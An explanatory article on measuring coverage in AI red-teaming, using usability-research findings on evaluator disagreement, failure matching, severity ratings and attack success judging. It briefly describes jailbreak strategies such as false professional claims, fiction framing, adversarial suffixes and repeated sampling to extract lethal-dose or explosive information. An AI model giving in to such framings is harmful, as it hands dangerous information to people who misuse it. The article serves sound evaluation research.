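# Why different red-teamers find different failures, and what that means for coverage

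## What is coverage in red-teaming, and what can usability testing say about it?

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, so that the people responsible for it learn how it fails and can fix it. The US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and the computer security field later adopted the term, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). Attacks on a language model are mostly written. A red-teamer, which can be a person or a program, sends the model requests meant to make it fail, such as by helping with a weapon, revealing private information or inventing a legal citation.

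Governments and companies rely on red-teaming. In October 2023, a US executive order required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team test results. The government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats red-teaming as a main part of risk assessment.

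Red-teaming exercises vary widely in who does the attacking. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six published exercises and found that the attackers included teams of hand-picked experts, crowds from crowdwork sites or public events, and language models that developers had prompted or trained to attack. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) later reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. Large developers now combine several approaches. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used human experts, outside testers and more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

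By contrast, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public online exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. The participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

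*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how one company runs a red-teaming session. The red-teamer gets access to some version of the model, perhaps an early one without safety measures, through a chat window, a programming interface or a special testing platform. Written instructions describe the model and may name risk areas to probe or leave the red-teamer free to explore. When something goes wrong, the red-teamer records the prompt, the output, a category, a risk level and usually the reasons for that level. Staff then decide whether the output breaks an existing policy. The company often publishes a summary in a system card, a document that many developers release with a new model.

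One such record is a finding. A failure is a distinct way in which the model goes wrong, and the number of failures can differ a lot from the number of findings. If three red-teamers each get the same poison recipe by the same trick, they have recorded three findings but found only one failure. Both counts also differ from the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Feffer, Qian and colleagues used that rate to score 22,500 automated attacks in their experiment, which suited their aim of comparing instructions. But a program that exploits one weakness a thousand times can have a very high attack success rate while finding only one failure.

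### Three things that "coverage" can mean

A system card reports what the red team found, but to judge the model, the reader also needs some idea of what the team missed. A short list of findings can come from a sound model or from a weak search. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". It adds that the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change which risks the team finds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Both warnings are correct, but neither includes an estimate of how much the testing missed.

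Kennedy and colleagues consider coverage the main objective of red-teaming and describe it as a comprehensive view of a model's entire "harm surface". But people use the word for at least three different things, and a team can do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage most naturally means the share of existing failures that the team found. If a model has 200 distinct failures and the team found 50, coverage is 25%. Nobody can compute this directly, because the total number of failures is unknown. There may not even be a fixed total. Nielsen and Molich (1990) faced the same difficulty with computer interfaces in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*. A flaw that stops one user may never bother another, so the problems of an interface do not form a fixed set. Nielsen and Molich settled for counting any flaw that could be expected to bother some users during reasonable use. With language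 models, the definition of failure can also change after the test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when no existing policy addresses a finding, the company has to decide whether to write one.

Coverage can also mean the share of a list of risk areas that somebody probed. In another exercise that Kennedy and colleagues describe, held at a security conference in October 2024, two teams attacked office software under six risk categories from a published typology. A team that tries all six has covered 100% of the list. This number is easy to get, and evaluators can use it to spot neglected areas. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that crowds working under time pressure kept to areas where attacks were easy, so areas needing more complex attacks may have gone completely untested.

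A list doesn't show whether a risk was tested with one lazy prompt or a week of expert work, and it includes only the risks somebody thought of beforehand. When red-teamers tested the speech functions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Ahmad and colleagues give this as an example of a novel risk, and a list drawn up in advance might well have omitted it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery", since the instructions already limit which harms an exercise can find.

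Finally, coverage can mean that further testing is unlikely to find anything new. This matters to someone deciding whether to pay for one more red-teamer. The chance of a new finding depends on who the next tester is and what that tester tries, so a low chance with more of the same testing gives little assurance about a different kind of attacker.

A red team can stop finding new failures even when most of the model's failures remain undiscovered. A failure's detection probability is the chance that one tester finds it in one session. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has 100 failures. The team has found the ten easy ones, and each of the other 90 has a detection probability of 1 in 10,000. If finding one failure doesn't change the chance of finding another, the next tester has a probability of $1 - 0.9999^{90}$, a little under 1%, of finding any of those 90 in one session.

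Now suppose the team has found 95 of the 100 failures, and each of the remaining five has a detection probability of 0.3. The next tester finds something new with probability $1 - 0.7^{5}$, about 83%, even though the team has already found 95% of the failures. The 83% is the useful figure for deciding whether to keep testing. The ninety rare failures in the earlier case are more worrying than they look when the decision is whether to release the model, because a product with millions of users gives far more chances to hit them than any test does.

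### Why usability research is relevant

Usability researchers have faced this problem for decades. Usability evaluators inspect an interface, or watch people use it, and report where users run into trouble. A company uses several evaluators for much the same reason it uses several red-teamers, and it does not know how many problems there are to find. The field is useful here because researchers have repeatedly had several people evaluate the same system independently, then compared the results. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 data points on agreement between evaluators, from studies dated 1990 to 2008. By contrast, a red-team campaign that assigns each expert a different domain produces little overlap to measure.

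*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, found that red teams currently overlook user research or give it low priority.

Most of the evidence on agreement comes from three methods:

- In a heuristic evaluation, the evaluator looks over an interface and judges it, ideally against a short list of principles. Nielsen and Molich used nine, among them "provide feedback" and "prevent errors".
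- In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator goes through a task one action at a time and answers set questions at each step, such as whether the user will see that the action is possible. Wharton, Bradford and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure in *Applying Cognitive Walkthroughs to More Complex User Interfaces*.
- In a think-aloud test, users try out the product and voice their thoughts, either during use or afterwards, while an evaluator watches and listens for problems. Usability testers have worked this way since the early 1980s, according to Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*.

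These methods also run into the problem of the list. The teams that Wharton and colleagues studied each walked through two to seven tasks and stopped after 6 to 15 hours. A full evaluation of one such interface would have taken 100 hours or more. Different methods also find different problems. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991), four groups evaluated one software product before its release, each with a different technique. Heuristic evaluation by specialists found the most serious problems for the least effort, along with many low-priority ones.

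Unlike red-teamers, usability evaluators look for ordinary problems, without an adversary in mind. The interfaces in the early studies were also small. One design that Nielsen and Molich used fitted on a single page and had 30 known problems, whereas nobody can read everything a language model might write. Heuristic evaluation is probably the usability method most like an expert's open-ended red-teaming session, because in both one person has to decide where to look and recognise problems when they appear. In a think-aloud test, the users run into the problems and the evaluator only has to recognise them.

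Even so, all three methods show the evaluator effect, in which people who apply the same method to the same interface report markedly different problems. In Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, *The evaluator effect* (2003), the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%.

### Reading a detection matrix

A small example shows what such a percentage measures. Testers A, B and C examine the same system, which has six failures. A finds failures 1, 2 and 3. B finds 1 and 4. C finds 1, 2 and 5. Nobody finds failure 6. A table with one row per tester and one column per failure is a detection matrix:

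| Tester | Failure 1 | Failure 2 | Failure 3 | Failure 4 | Failure 5 | Failure 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | found | found | found | – | – | – |
| B | found | – | – | found | – | – |
| C | found | found | – | – | found | – |
| *Number of finders* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nielsen and Molich printed real matrices of this kind, using black and white squares to show who found what. A real matrix has no column for failure 6, because nobody found it. They wrote of the "known" number of problems in each interface because the next person might always find a new one.

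The matrix holds eight findings, which reduce to five known failures. This reduction requires matching, which means judging that different testers' reports describe the same failure, as with A's and C's reports of failure 2. Failures 3, 4 and 5 are singletons, meaning that exactly one tester found each. Singletons show how much a result depends on who took part. Without B, for example, the team would have missed failure 4. Singletons are common in practice. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John report in *The evaluator effect in usability studies* that four evaluators who separately analysed the same videotaped test sessions detected 93 problems between them, 46% of which were singletons.

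The example also gives a discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failures against the number of testers. One tester finds 2.67 failures on average, any two together find 4, and all three find 5. Each additional tester adds fewer new failures. Usability researchers have a well-known and much disputed formula for how fast the curve flattens.

Any-two agreement compares the testers in pairs. For each pair, divide the number of failures that both found by the number that at least one of them found, then average over all pairs. If $F_i$ is the set of failures that tester $i$ found and there are $n$ testers, then

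$$\text{any-two agreement} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|F_i \cap F_j|}{|F_i \cup F_j|}$$

A and B found four failures between them (1, 2, 3 and 4), and both found failure 1, which gives 1/4. A and C share 2/4 of the failures they found between them, and B and C share 1/4. The mean is 1/3.

MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* credits the measure to Hertzum and Jacobsen, who had considered kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, and found that it would not work. One obstacle is that kappa counts the cases both raters missed. For A and B in the matrix, those would include failure 6, which nobody knows about.

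The unknown column also distorts a more obvious measure, the share of failures that each tester found. A, B and C found 60%, 40% and 60% of the five known failures, an average of 53%. Against all six failures, the average is 44%. A real team can compute only the 53%, which overstates its testers' performance. Sauro notes that, at the extreme, a lone evaluator always scores 100%, because the total is that evaluator's own list, and that two evaluators with no findings in common still average 50%.

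Any-two agreement avoids this trap because it is calculated only from failures that at least one tester found. For the same reason, it cannot measure coverage. If all three testers had found only failure 1, their agreement would have been 100%, but they would have missed five of the six failures. A, B and C together missed only one failure, even though their agreement was just one third.

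## How much do usability evaluators agree on what is wrong?

Two evaluators can report different problems because they watched different users or set them different tasks. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, ruled this out by giving four evaluators the same four videotaped test sessions. Nearly half of the 93 problems reported were found by only one evaluator, and only 20% were found by all four. The average evaluator found about half of the 93, according to *If I mentioned the ‘observer effect’ in usability testing*, an article from Userfocus, a firm that trains usability testers. A company that hired only one of the four would therefore have missed about half the problems on average, and which ones it missed would have depended on whom it hired.

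The result was awkward for researchers too, because they use usability tests as a yardstick for other evaluation methods, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out. If a heuristic evaluation misses a problem that a usability test found, that doesn't necessarily show a weakness of heuristic evaluation, because another evaluator watching the same test might have missed the problem as well.

Four people are a small sample, but other studies found similar results. Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, *The evaluator effect*, found any-two agreement between 5% and 65%. The effect appeared among novice and experienced evaluators, for cosmetic and severe problems, and in simple and complex systems. None of the three main methods did consistently better than the others. Hertzum and Jacobsen were not surprised by disagreement in heuristic evaluation, which is informal, but found it more notable in cognitive walkthroughs,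 which follow a strict procedure, and in think-aloud tests.

The review's range is too wide to predict how much a particular pair of evaluators will agree. Sauro's larger collection of 33 figures has a range at least as wide, from 4% to 75%, with a median of 27%. The studies behind those figures differed in their methods, tasks and users, and sometimes the evaluators looked at different parts of the product. Separating studies in which evaluators did their own testing from those in which they all watched the same sessions helps make sense of the range.

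### Professional teams working in their own way

Most of the evidence on independent testing by professionals comes from the Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE) studies, which Rolf Molich began in 1998. In each round, several teams evaluate the same product without consulting each other, and the organisers then compare the reports.

In the first round, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar program, and only one problem appeared in all four reports. By Sauro's count, the teams reported 162 problems in total, and any-two agreement averaged about 4%. Two of the teams reported 100 different problems between them and had only two in common. In the second round, nine teams studied the Hotmail website, and any-two agreement was about 7%.

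For the fourth round, in March 2003, 17 professional teams evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York, with particular attention to its reservation system. According to *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable* (Molich, Jeffries and Dumas, 2007), the teams had one to five members and an average of 15 years' combined usability experience. Nine teams had two weeks to run usability tests. The other eight had one week to do expert reviews, which rely on the reviewer's judgement without any users.

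The organisers counted 340 different issues in the 17 reports. Only nine were reported by more than half the teams, and 205 (60%) were reported by only one team. Of those 205, 61 were rated serious or critical.

Some of this disagreement probably came from how the teams wrote their reports. The organisers had asked each team for no more than 50 problems, according to Lauesen and Musgrove's *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (2005), and seven teams handed in 49 or 50. A team that hit the limit may have left out problems it had noticed. The other ten teams reported between 20 and 36 problems each, and unequal lists limit any-two agreement. A team with 20 problems and a team with 50 can reach at most 40% agreement (20/50), even if everything on the short list is also on the long one. The counts also depend on how problems are matched. When Lauesen and Musgrove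 sorted the same reports themselves, they counted 145 distinct problems, of which 54 (37%) were singletons.

The choice between testing and expert review explains little of the disagreement. Lauesen and Musgrove found that the data closely fitted the assumption that testing teams and review teams had the same chance of detecting a given problem. Teams that used the same method still disagreed with each other. Sauro lists any-two agreement of 17% among teams that ran usability tests and 10.5% among those that did expert reviews.

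A more serious objection is that in most rounds, teams could choose their own tasks and users, as well as the number of users. Suppose one hotel team had asked its users to book a room for a single night, and another had asked for two rooms for a week. The two groups of users would have run into different problems even if the people watching them were equally good. Effort also varied, with teams in the second round spending anywhere from 16 to 218 person-hours. Sauro, who reports the criticism, replies that this freedom was part of Molich's point, because practitioners agree so little on how to look for problems.

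The reply is fair if the question is how much a client's results depend on the team it hires, since the client also gets that team's choice of tasks and users. But we can't tell from the early rounds how much evaluators would still disagree if they all looked at the same evidence. Both questions matter for red-teaming. Red-teamers who each decide what to try are much like the hotel teams, while staff who review a shared set of transcripts are more like evaluators watching the same tapes.

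### The same recordings for everyone

Molich's later rounds added controls. Some specified the tasks, and the ninth, in 2011, gave the evaluators recordings of test sessions run by someone else. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) reports the results for 19 professionals. According to Userfocus, they averaged 17 years' experience of usability evaluation and more than 100 tests each.

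The recordings showed five users trying to price a move to Denver on the website of U-Haul, an American truck-rental company. Nine of the professionals watched moderated sessions, in which a test leader accompanies the user. The other ten watched unmoderated sessions, in which the user works alone. In the moderated condition, each professional reported an average of 33% of the problems that the nine had reported between them. In the unmoderated condition, the average was 32%. Any-two agreement was 31% and 30%, as Sauro, Atkins and colleagues report in *Is What You See What You Get?*

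Afterwards the participants met in small groups to merge their findings. Thirteen of the 19 said they had overlooked critical or serious problems that others in their group had caught. Another 16 professionals took part in a second run of the study at a conference in Chemnitz, Germany. Together the 35 participants reported 169 problems with the site, which was not especially complex. Of these problems, 37% were reported by only one participant, and nobody reported more than half.

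Two other studies used the same design. In one of them, *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006), 44 practitioners and graduate students watched the same ten-minute recording and wrote up the problems they saw. Three judges then decided which problems each report identified. The average evaluator found 22% of the problems, and any-two agreement was 37%.

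Sauro and colleagues gave four researchers 16 recordings of people looking for a nonstop flight from Denver to Los Angeles on the United Airlines website. Merging duplicates and discarding comments that did not describe a problem left 38 problems. Of these, 18% were found by all four researchers and 47% by only one, which is almost the same split as in the 1998 study. The most experienced of the four had watched more than ten thousand test sessions over ten years and still missed 12 of the 38 problems.

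| Study | Evaluators | Share of known problems found by the average evaluator | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and colleagues | 4 | 52% | 42% |
| Sauro and colleagues | 4 | 51% | 41% |
| Hertzum and colleagues, moderated | 9 | 33% | 31% |
| Hertzum and colleagues, unmoderated | 10 | 32% | 30% |
| Capra | 44 | 22% | 37% |

The figures in the third column are much lower for the larger studies, but much of that fall could reflect the longer lists of known problems that larger groups produce, rather than worse evaluators. Capra found in a simulation that a study with only a few evaluators would have overestimated how thorough each one was. Any-two agreement avoids this distortion, and the five results on that measure lie between 30% and 42%.

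To judge whether 30% or 40% is low, it helps to know what chance alone would produce. Suppose that two evaluators each notice half of a product's problems, independently of each other, and that every problem is equally easy to notice. They will both notice a quarter of the problems, and at least one of them will notice three quarters, so their agreement is one third. If each notices a share $p$ of the problems, the expected agreement is roughly

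$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

For the 22% in Capra's study, this gives about 12% agreement, compared with an actual 37%. For the 33% in the moderated U-Haul sessions, it gives 20%, compared with an actual 31%. So evaluators agree more than chance would predict. Some problems are probably obvious enough for most people to notice, while noticing many others depends on who is watching.

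### How much the controls help

Evaluators agree substantially more when they all watch the same sessions. In Sauro's collection, median agreement is 17% across studies in which evaluators did not all watch the same users. For studies in which they did, Sauro first reported 59%, but Sauro and colleagues lowered the figure to 48% after adding the two U-Haul results.

That revision mixes two kinds of average, since 59% was a median and 48% matches the mean. Recalculating from the individual results, with Capra's practitioners and students counted as one, lowers the median from 59% to 42% and the mean from 52% to 48%. The 42% median is the fairer comparison with the 17%.

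The higher figures in the controlled group are also less reliable than the lower ones. Three of them (59%, 64% and 75%) come from a single paper that used only two evaluators for each product. Sauro and colleagues argue that so few people had little opportunity to disagree. Using a single pair makes any-two agreement noisier but doesn't raise or lower it on average, so these three figures deserve less weight than a result averaged over dozens or hundreds of pairs. Without them, the median of the controlled results is about 38%.

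The shared sessions may not explain the whole gap between 17% and 42%, because the uncontrolled group includes many heuristic evaluations, which have no users to hold constant. A narrower comparison within Molich's series gives a similar result. Agreement was 17% among the professional teams that ran their own tests of the hotel site and about 30% among the professionals who watched recordings of the U-Haul site. This comparison is still rough because the websites were different. In both comparisons, agreement roughly doubles when evaluators share sessions, but well over half of the problems that two evaluators report between them still appear on only one of their lists.

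Tighter rules about what to report increase agreement a little. Sauro and colleagues told their researchers only to record "issues and problems", and some of them wrote down design suggestions or their own confusion rather than the users'. Agreement was 41% without those comments and would have been about 36% with them.

Some other differences seem to matter less than one might expect. The U-Haul results were nearly identical with and without a moderator. In Sauro's collection, Capra's practitioners and students both have an any-two agreement of 37%, though experience may well make an evaluator better at finding problems. Possible reasons why evaluators differ even when they have watched the same thing include vague goals and vague criteria for what counts as a problem.

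### Do evaluators at least agree on the serious problems?

Evaluators in the 1998 study agreed more on severe problems than on problems overall. Of the severe problems, 41% were detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one; for all problems, the figures were 20% and 46%. According to Userfocus, people who hear about the study usually suppose that overzealous evaluators had padded their lists with trivia, and these figures partly support that. In the U-Haul study, participants in the moderated group reported on average 50% of the problems that at least one of them had called critical or serious. In the unmoderated group, the average was 40%.

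The U-Haul comparison probably overstates how much evaluators agree. A problem that eight people report has eight chances to be rated highly, while a problem that one person reports has only one, so selecting problems that anyone rated highly favors those that many people reported. The effect is stronger in Userfocus' observation that agreement reached 70% to 78% on problems that two or more participants had rated critical, because that criterion excludes every problem that only one person reported.

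Capra's study is a better test because the judges rated the problems' severity separately from the evaluators. Any-two agreement was 50% for severe problems, compared with 37% for all problems. Evaluators do seem to agree more on severe problems, but the average evaluator still found only 34% of them in a ten-minute recording.

Evaluators also disagree about which problems are severe. Jacobsen and colleagues had each of their four evaluators choose the ten most severe problems from the full list of 93, which included problems the evaluator had missed. No problem appeared on all four lists. Eleven appeared on more than one, and four of those eleven had been missed on the tapes by at least two of the evaluators.

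The professionals in the U-Haul study did not agree much better when they had a rating scale. Hertzum and colleagues found that, of the problems several participants reported, 24% in the moderated group and 30% in the unmoderated group were rated "critical" by one participant and "minor" by another.

Severe problems are more likely to be detected, but disagreement over severity can undo this advantage. In their recount of the hotel reports, Lauesen and Musgrove kept only the reports that gave a problem the highest severity rating, which meant that users would fail at their task. Of the 49 problems with this rating, 31 (63%) received it from only one team. Other teams had often seen the same problem but thought it less serious. For example, ten teams reported that it was difficult to compare the promotional price with the normal price, but some considered this serious and others minor. A client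 who planned to fix only the worst problems would therefore have had a different list of repairs from each team.

Before the second U-Haul run in Chemnitz, the organisers tried to reduce this disagreement by writing a more detailed severity scale, which proved harder than they expected. On the original scale, 28% of the problems reported by more than one person had received both minor and critical ratings. On the new scale, 52% received a minor rating from one participant and a critical or higher rating from another. At least seven of the 16 participants misused the new top grade, which the organisers had reserved for life-threatening or financially ruinous problems. Some participants gave it to anything they thought the company ought to fix.

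## When do two testers count as having found the same failure?

Every agreement figure above depends on which reports were matched as describing the same problem. Evaluators rarely word a problem the same way, so matching takes judgement, and the figures change with how that judgement is made.

Suppose two red-teamers attack a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Tester A claims to be a nurse and gets the model to state a lethal dose of a sedative. Tester B asks for a realistic scene in a novel and gets a lethal dose of a painkiller. They have found the same failure if it is described broadly, as the model stating lethal doses to anyone who offers a reason for asking. A narrower description makes it two failures, because the model disclosed one dose in response to a false claim about the user's job and the other in response to a request for fiction.

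Suppose each tester has two more findings, and one of A's plainly matches one of B's. On the narrow description, the testers share one failure out of five, so their agreement is 20%. On the broad description, they share two out of four, so it is 50%. Counting one more pair as a match more than doubles the agreement. It also reduces the total from five failures to four, and the number found by only one tester from four to two.

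Broader descriptions usually raise agreement, but they can also lower it. If the matcher then decided that the two shared failures were the same failure, agreement would fall from 2/4 to 1/3. The agreement figure is meaningless when descriptions are extremely broad or extremely narrow. If the only failure on the list is "the model gave a bad answer", any two testers who found anything agree completely. Two testers almost never agree if a match requires word-for-word identical outputs.

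### Who does the matching

Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson were already complaining in *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* (1997) that matching lacked rigour. They studied methods that predict usability problems. Researchers check these methods by matching the predictions against the problems users actually meet. The warning had little effect on how researchers reported their work. Of the studies Sauro reviewed, only Molich and Dumas's report on the hotel website defined when two statements described the same problem. In the others, somebody (usually the authors) decided without describing how.

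In 2008, Hornbæk and Frøkjær published an experiment on matching usability problems. Fifty novice evaluators ran usability tests and then compared the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts in human–computer interaction independently analysed the same problems. Agreement between evaluators was about 40% and depended little on who did the matching. Sauro lists 41% when individual experts did the matching and 47% when groups of students did.

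The averages were similar, but the groupings were very different. Hornbæk and Frøkjær write that individuals, teams and experts "fundamentally disagree about which problems are similar". For example, one evaluator might report problem 1 and another might report problems 2 and 3. A matcher who pairs 1 with 2 and a matcher who pairs 1 with 3 will both count two distinct problems and 50% agreement. But they disagree about which of the second evaluator's problems the first evaluator confirmed, and a client may well use that confirmation to decide what to fix.

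Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that the evaluator effect depends heavily on how problems are matched. They proposed treating matching as a way of making sense of the problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods*, a later critique of the field, challenges seven dogmas, including the assumption that usability problems are real.

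Their companion study, *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), gives some support to this view. In it, 52 novices matched the same set of problem descriptions using one of four techniques. One technique grouped problems that had similar solutions, and another grouped them as part of setting priorities for the application's owner. The other two relied on published models for describing or classifying problems. The techniques produced different groupings and different numbers of unique problems. We would expect this if the right grouping depends on what the list is for. For example, a designer who will replace a menu may treat two complaints about it as one job, even if they describe separate obstacles for its users.

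Law and Hvannberg (2008), in *Problems of Consolidating Usability Problems*, had ten students extract problems from written reports of test sessions and merge duplicates in their own lists. About a week later, they met in pairs to combine their lists. The students merged 39% of the problems in one task and 51% in the other when working alone, compared with 81% and 77% in pairs. Law and Hvannberg suspected that social pressure contributed to the increase, since the pairs tended to settle on broad problem types that avoided an argument.

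A simpler explanation is that the students working alone were comparing what happened to two different users, whereas each pair was comparing two people's notes on the same users, which ought to contain more duplicates. A small replication with eight students, *Novice Evaluators’ Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively* (2017), found a similar tendency but kept the same sequence of tasks. *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined* (2020) avoided this problem by giving 45 novices the same job of merging four lists, either alone or with a partner, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

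### What this leaves of the evaluator effect

Bad matching seems unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between evaluators, though after the 2008 experiment we can't rule it out. Suppose two evaluators find the same 30 problems, but the matcher fails to recognise some of the pairs. For measured agreement to fall from 100% to 30%, roughly the figure for the recordings of the truck-rental website, the matcher would have to miss more than half of the true matches. It would recognise only 14 of the 30 pairs, giving 14 shared problems out of an apparent 46.

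The participants' own reactions are better evidence that evaluators really do miss problems. Most of the professionals who watched the truck-rental recordings for Hertzum and colleagues said afterwards that they had overlooked critical or serious problems, a judgment that didn't depend on an outside matcher. The hotel study suggests that both matching and real differences between teams affect the overlap. When Lauesen and Musgrove re-sorted its reports, the share of problems reported by only one team fell sharply but remained above a third. Matching can also be too lenient, which makes evaluators look more alike than they are.

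So the evaluator effect remains, but its size is less certain than the percentages suggest. A gap of five or ten points between two studies means little if they used different matchers. The list of failures that only one tester found is probably the least reliable result, because judging two of them to be the same failure removes both from the list.

### What one failure is in a language model

Red-teamers have more ways to draw the line than usability evaluators do. They can treat each harmful output as a failure, or each prompt, each strategy, each kind of harm or each underlying weakness. These do not simply run from narrow to broad. Add a third red-teamer, C, who uses B's request for a scene in a novel to get instructions for an explosive:

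| What counts as one failure | A and B | B and C | Failures among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output or prompt | different | different | 3 |
| Strategy | different | same | 2 |
| Kind of harm | same | different | 2 |
| Underlying weakness | unknown | unknown | 1 to 3 |

Counting by strategy and counting by harm both give two failures, but they pair B with different testers, which the total alone doesn't show.

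The rule for deciding whether two failures are the same can greatly change the totals. In software testing, a technique called fuzzing feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes. *GPTrace* (Herter and Açilan, 2025) covers more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs, which belonged to 50 labels, an average of about 6,000 inputs per label. Organisers of red-teaming competitions face the same problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 8,648 successful attacks after removing exact duplicates for each model and target behaviour, and separately analyses the strategies and templates behind them.

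Ideally, one would count underlying weaknesses, because developers need to repair those. This is practical when the tested system is ordinary code. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software search a production codebase for security flaws. Different models described the same flaw in different words, so a review process mapped their reports to root causes and confirmed 265 of those causes. With code, an engineer can point to the faulty lines and check whether one repair removes both symptoms. A language model has no such lines. Its developer can retrain it and see whether A's and B's attacks both stop working, but retraining also changes a great deal else, so the result is weak evidence about whether the two attacks had a common cause.

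One way to avoid matching failures case by case is to define a grid in advance. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides model behaviour into a 25-by-25 grid of 625 cells and counts failures in the same cell as the same failure. The overlap between any two of its five target models, calculated in the same way as any-two agreement, ranges from 48% to 69%. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result, but a coarser or finer grid would give a different one.

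Written instructions for matching failures need a rule for doubtful cases. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a test of search systems that includes searches for conversations in which a language model failed, uses two rules that give opposite answers for the same borderline pair. When a language model tidies up the raw failure labels, it is told to keep labels separate if in doubt. When it later checks whether a proposed search duplicates an existing one, it must treat the two as duplicates unless they clearly differ in mechanism or behaviour. Both rules are reasonable, because merging too many labels would permanently lose failures, while near-identical searches would add little to the test.

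### Findings that do not repeat

A usability evaluator who replays a recording sees the same events every time, but the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.

Randomness in the model's responses lowers overlap even between testers who think exactly alike. Suppose two red-teamers send the same 100 prompts once each, and every prompt has a one in five chance of working each time. On average, 36 prompts will work for at least one tester and 4 will work for both, so their agreement is about 11%. If the same testers send each prompt to the same model ten times and count a failure when any attempt works, the expected agreement rises to about 81%.

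Automated testers also vary from run to run. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran their searches twice on the same code, and the overlap between a model's two sets of security flaws ranged from 35% to 83%, depending on the model. If two runs of the same tester overlap by only 35%, a 35% overlap between that tester and another is no evidence that the two have different abilities or habits.

It makes sense to report repeatability alongside the number of distinct failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses separate measures for the rate at which a method finds unique, validated vulnerabilities and for whether a vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials.

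The number of attempts also distorts attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that published rates often give the share of attack goals (such as getting help with a phishing site) achieved at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and that researchers allow different numbers of tries per goal. One earlier study reported 89% for a new method and 31% for an established one called GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request. The new method got 392 outputs per goal and needed only one to succeed, while GCG got a single output. An attack that works just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

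Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no special technique, to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times, with the randomness of the model's outputs set high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attack methods in a large published comparison had reached 88% on the same model. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't exact, but much of the attackers' apparent skill may have come from making many attempts.

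### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A judge has to accept two findings as failures before anyone can match them. In red-teaming research the judge is usually a program, and researchers seldom say what it should count as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only 11 measured how varied the attacks were. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the judging model to decide.

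Wan and colleagues then tested eight automated judges on identical outputs. One checked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", three were safety classifiers, and four were prompts asking GPT-4o for a verdict. The outputs came from two attacks on two older Llama models, with 520 harmful requests for each pairing of attack and model. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 outputs from the GCG attack by hand, under a written criterion, and counted 48 successes.

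The judges agreed on most of those 1,040 outputs, but their disagreements fell almost entirely on the cases that would go into a red team's report. All eight rejected 918 outputs, most of which were attacks that had plainly failed. Of the 122 outputs that at least one judge counted as a success, all eight accepted only 10, or 8%. The disputed outputs included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successes.

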